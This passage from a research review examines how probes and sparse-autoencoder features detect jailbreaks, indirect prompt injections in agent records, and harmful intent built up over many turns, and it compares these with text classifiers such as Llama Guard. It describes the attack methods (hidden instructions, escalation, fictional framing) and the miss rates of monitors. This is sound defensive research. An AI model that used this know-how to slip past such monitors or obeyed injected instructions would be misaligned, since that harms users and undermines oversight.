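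$$W_{A\to B} = f_A \cdot \frac{1}{T_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T_A} \mathbf{d}_A\cdot\mathbf{g}^{(t)} .$$

Here $f_A$ is the strength of $A$ in its turn, $T_A$ is the number of tokens in that turn, and $\mathbf{d}_A$ is the direction of $A$. The gradient $\mathbf{g}^{(t)}$ describes how the input to $B$, averaged over the turn where $B$ is active, changes with the activation at token $t$. If $A$ has strength 3, and moving one unit along $\mathbf{d}_A$ at a single token raises the input to $B$ by 0.02 on average, the weight is $3 \times 0.02 = 0.06$.

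The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. An algorithm kept the nodes responsible for 80% of the influence on the model's output and the edges responsible for 98% of the influence between nodes. That left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, still far too many to read. Der and colleagues then worked by hand from a feature for the repetitive output, following the strongest edges back and grouping similar features.

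| Layer | Feature in the chain |
|---|---|
| 21 | Repetitive, looping or degenerate text |
| 16 | Jailbreak prompts that try to override AI safety rules |
| 11 | Design, history and construction of nuclear weapons |
| 6 | Standard disclaimers about AI safety and the model's limits |

In this chain, the jailbreak feature contributes heavily to the repetition, and features from earlier turns contribute to the jailbreak feature. Judging by their descriptions, the nuclear weapons feature represents a topic, the jailbreak feature represents attack wording, and the disclaimers probably represent the model's earlier reluctance. None of the four represents what the user wanted. The chain also ends at the repetition, so it explains why the model broke down better than why it stopped refusing.

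The chain also passes through different features in different turns, rather than one feature that lasts the whole conversation. This fits a model that retrieves information from earlier turns at least as well as one that keeps representing the user's intent throughout.

When Der and colleagues tried to build the same kind of subgraph with per-token features, they found no feature for adversarial prompts. The edges led back to features for chemical compound names and the data format JSON, which have no obvious connection to the repetition. But the per-token SAE in the same group's persona search had several features for jailbreaks, so such features may be missing only from the SAEs at the four layers used for the graph.

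Der and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this chat and built the subgraph by hand. Pruning left 110,000 edges, so anyone looking for a sensible explanation has many paths to choose from.

They tested the edges more systematically on 300 other chats, 100 each with two, four and six turns. For each chat and each of three kinds of SAE, they took the 40 strongest edges between layers. For each edge, they added one unit of the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature. Across the 36,000 interventions, the target nearly always moved in the direction the edge predicted, with at least 95% agreement in every graph.

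The size of the change also correlated with the edge weight, though less closely in longer chats. The correlation would fall short of 1 even if every edge were exact, because an edge weight includes the source feature's strength while the intervention moves every source by the same amount. For example, if two features of strength 1 and 5 affect their targets equally per unit, their edge weights differ by a factor of five, but the interventions produce the same change.

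The longest of these chats is less than half as long as the 14-turn chat, and the interventions test single edges rather than chains of edges. A direct test would be to remove the jailbreak feature from the 14-turn chat and check whether the model still ends in repetition.

### An injected instruction, 350 tokens later

Harmful intent can also come from someone other than the user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text, such as an email or web page, that an AI agent reads while working for its user. The agent may act on the instruction hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor benefits from a signal that lasts. Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features provide such a signal in their Persistent SAE, where each feature has a decaying memory.

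The researchers used records of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct agents from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and travel booking. Some records contained an injection and others only harmless content. Of the records with an injection, the researchers kept only those where the agent didn't complete the attacker's task. After a successful attack, a probe could detect the suspicious bank transfer even if the instruction itself left no lasting signal.

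A separate model, Gemma-2-2B, then read each record as an outside monitor. The researchers trained a probe on its activations at the last token of the untrusted text, then applied it without retraining up to 350 tokens later. The fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the best detection at that last token, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

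The SAE's memory alone probably can't explain this. The slowest feature among the published examples loses half its state about every eight tokens, so almost none of it is left after 350 tokens. The slow features must keep firing for the signal to last. Luo and colleagues also suggest that both the memory and renewed firing contribute.

The renewed firing could mean that Gemma still represents the injection, or that the later text refers to it. An agent that resists an attack may well tell its user that it found a suspicious instruction, so keeping only failed attacks doesn't remove every clue from the text. A classifier given only the words after the injection would show how well the injection can be detected from those words alone. The poor results for fast features are also ambiguous, because the information may still be present in a form that the original probe can't read. Retraining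 the probe at each distance would test that.

To test whether the signal affects Gemma's judgement, the researchers ended each record with a yes-or-no question about whether to flag it. For each set of features, they combined the 128 with the largest probe weights into one direction. They added this direction to the activation at the question's last token, or subtracted it, scaled to 10% of the activation's length. They measured the effect as half the difference between the two yes-minus-no margins.

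Slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance, while directions from ordinary SAEs had small or negative effects. But a direction that favours the word "yes" would also score well. Luo and colleagues could rule this out by asking whether the record was safe, so that a correct detection required a "no". The slow direction also combined 128 of the 164 slow features, so the result doesn't identify a single feature for injections.

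All of these activations come from Gemma, which took no part in the original task, so the experiment shows nothing about what the Llama agent represented. Luo and colleagues don't claim that persistent states affected the agent's actions. The 350-token distance is also short for a chat, only three or four turns of 100 tokens each.

### Harmful intent that builds up

An attacker who spreads a request over several turns can keep each message harmless on its own. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector must therefore use the dialogue history. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, how an attacker organises the intent determines whether it is visible in one message, over a whole session or only across several sessions. In the last case, no feature in a plain chat model could track the full intent, because no single context contains it.

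Research on intent over several turns mostly uses probes and single directions rather than SAE features. Husieva and Alvarez tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against three automated attacks of up to ten turns. One attack escalates gradually, another approaches the subject through fictional characters, and the third follows a strategy planned in advance. They took activations at the last token of the user's message and computed harmfulness directions by subtracting the mean for benign goals from the mean for harmful ones.

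The harmfulness directions separated harmful chats from benign ones better in the middle and late turns than in the early ones. Separation was best when the model read the whole chat and generally got worse when the researchers removed the earlier turns or merged everything into one message, so the signal depends on more than the latest message. The harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, a rough measure of readiness to comply. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

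Topic may explain some of this. The training goals were paired by topic, but the test goals weren't. The harmless test questions include why Napoleon invaded Russia and where to find the Hollywood Walk of Fame. A direction for sensitive subjects would separate these from harmful requests, and the separation would grow as an attack approached its real subject. The strongest direction also came from the final turns of attacks, which gives it an advantage in late turns.

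The directions from the three attacks had low to moderate similarity, and each generally worked best on the attack it came from. They may therefore capture the attacker's method as well as the harmful intent. Ideally, a representation of harmful intent would not depend on the method.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, looked for a signal in how activations change between turns. Their setting is an agent that holds private insurance details and a user who tries, over 20 turns, to obtain details that he shouldn't have. If $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the activation after turn $k$, a linear probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ learns from the changes $\mathbf{x}_k - \mathbf{x}_{k-1}$. The detector then adds up the probe's scores:

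$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\mathbf{w}\cdot\left(\mathbf{x}_k-\mathbf{x}_{k-1}\right) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\left(\mathbf{x}_t-\mathbf{x}_0\right).$$

The intermediate activations cancel, so the total depends only on the current activation and the starting one. For example, if the projection on $\mathbf{w}$ starts at 1 and goes to 3, 6 and then 2, the changes are 2, 3 and −4, and their sum is 1. The peak at 6 does not affect the sum. A high score late in the chat therefore means the signal is present in the model's activation at that point, not that the detector has accumulated it. A moving average of probe scores, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists among recent refinements, would keep some of the peak.

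The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 32B. Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and the firewall uses language models to filter what enters and leaves the agent.

| Detector | Attack chats missed | Harmless chats flagged or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 100% |
| Firewall | 2.5% | 100% |
| Probe on changes between turns | 0% | Probably 5% |

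Das and Fioretto list the probe's false-alarm rate as 0.05 in a column of percentages, but the figure is more likely a proportion, meaning 5%. The test set has at most 40 harmless chats, so a single false alarm would give a rate of at least 2.5%.

The comparison with text classifiers is also weaker evidence for the probe than it appears. Llama Guard flagged every harmless chat but only 35% of the attacks, which is worse than flagging at random. Perhaps the harmless users asked openly for sensitive details they were entitled to, while the attackers asked indirectly. Unlike Llama Guard, the probe was trained on chats of this kind, so a text classifier trained on the same chats would be a fairer comparison.

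Das and Fioretto compared the probe with an SAE only on single messages, using the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. They combined the SAE's features into one direction, weighting each feature by how much its activation differed between attacks and harmless messages. At its best layer, this direction classified 99.58% of messages correctly and missed no attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.0054%. The linear probe made no errors. The SAE was trained on *TinyStories*, a set of short, simple stories, so its success suggests that the task was easy. The result doesn't show that any single feature represents an intent to obtain private information, or that such a feature would last for 20 turns.

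*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with text classifiers more broadly, using data that differ from the probe's training data. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught. PromptGuard 2 is another text classifier.

| Input | Activation probe | Llama Guard | PromptGuard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 69.7% | 97.4% | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 71.2% | 28.9% | 48.5% |
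| Indirect injections | 66.7% | 27.4% | 37.3% |

Llama Guard is best at recognising harmful requests, while the probe is better when an attacker disguises the request or hides it in other text. These figures use fixed thresholds rather than equal false-alarm rates, which can greatly affect the comparison. One other text classifier caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. Another flagged only 4.2% of harmless inputs but missed every harmful request. The results are grouped by kind of attack, so they don't show how any detector performs as a chat gets longer.

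Text classifiers can also work on whole conversations. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, built one that encodes each turn compactly and then relates the turns to one another. On 14,038 conversations it reached an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 would mean it caught every attack with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7, the best competing detector, scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false-alarm rate.

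If a separate classifier can reliably detect growing harmful intent from the text, a probe's high accuracy may only reflect clues in the wording, as it may for the user's age and income. Harmless aims allow a cleaner test because refusals and attack wording don't interfere. An experimenter could end many chats with the same question about hiring a van, and mention a rent increase ten turns earlier in half of them. A "planning to move out" feature should be more active at that question in the chats that mention the rent increase. Ablating it there should make the replies more like those in the other chats.
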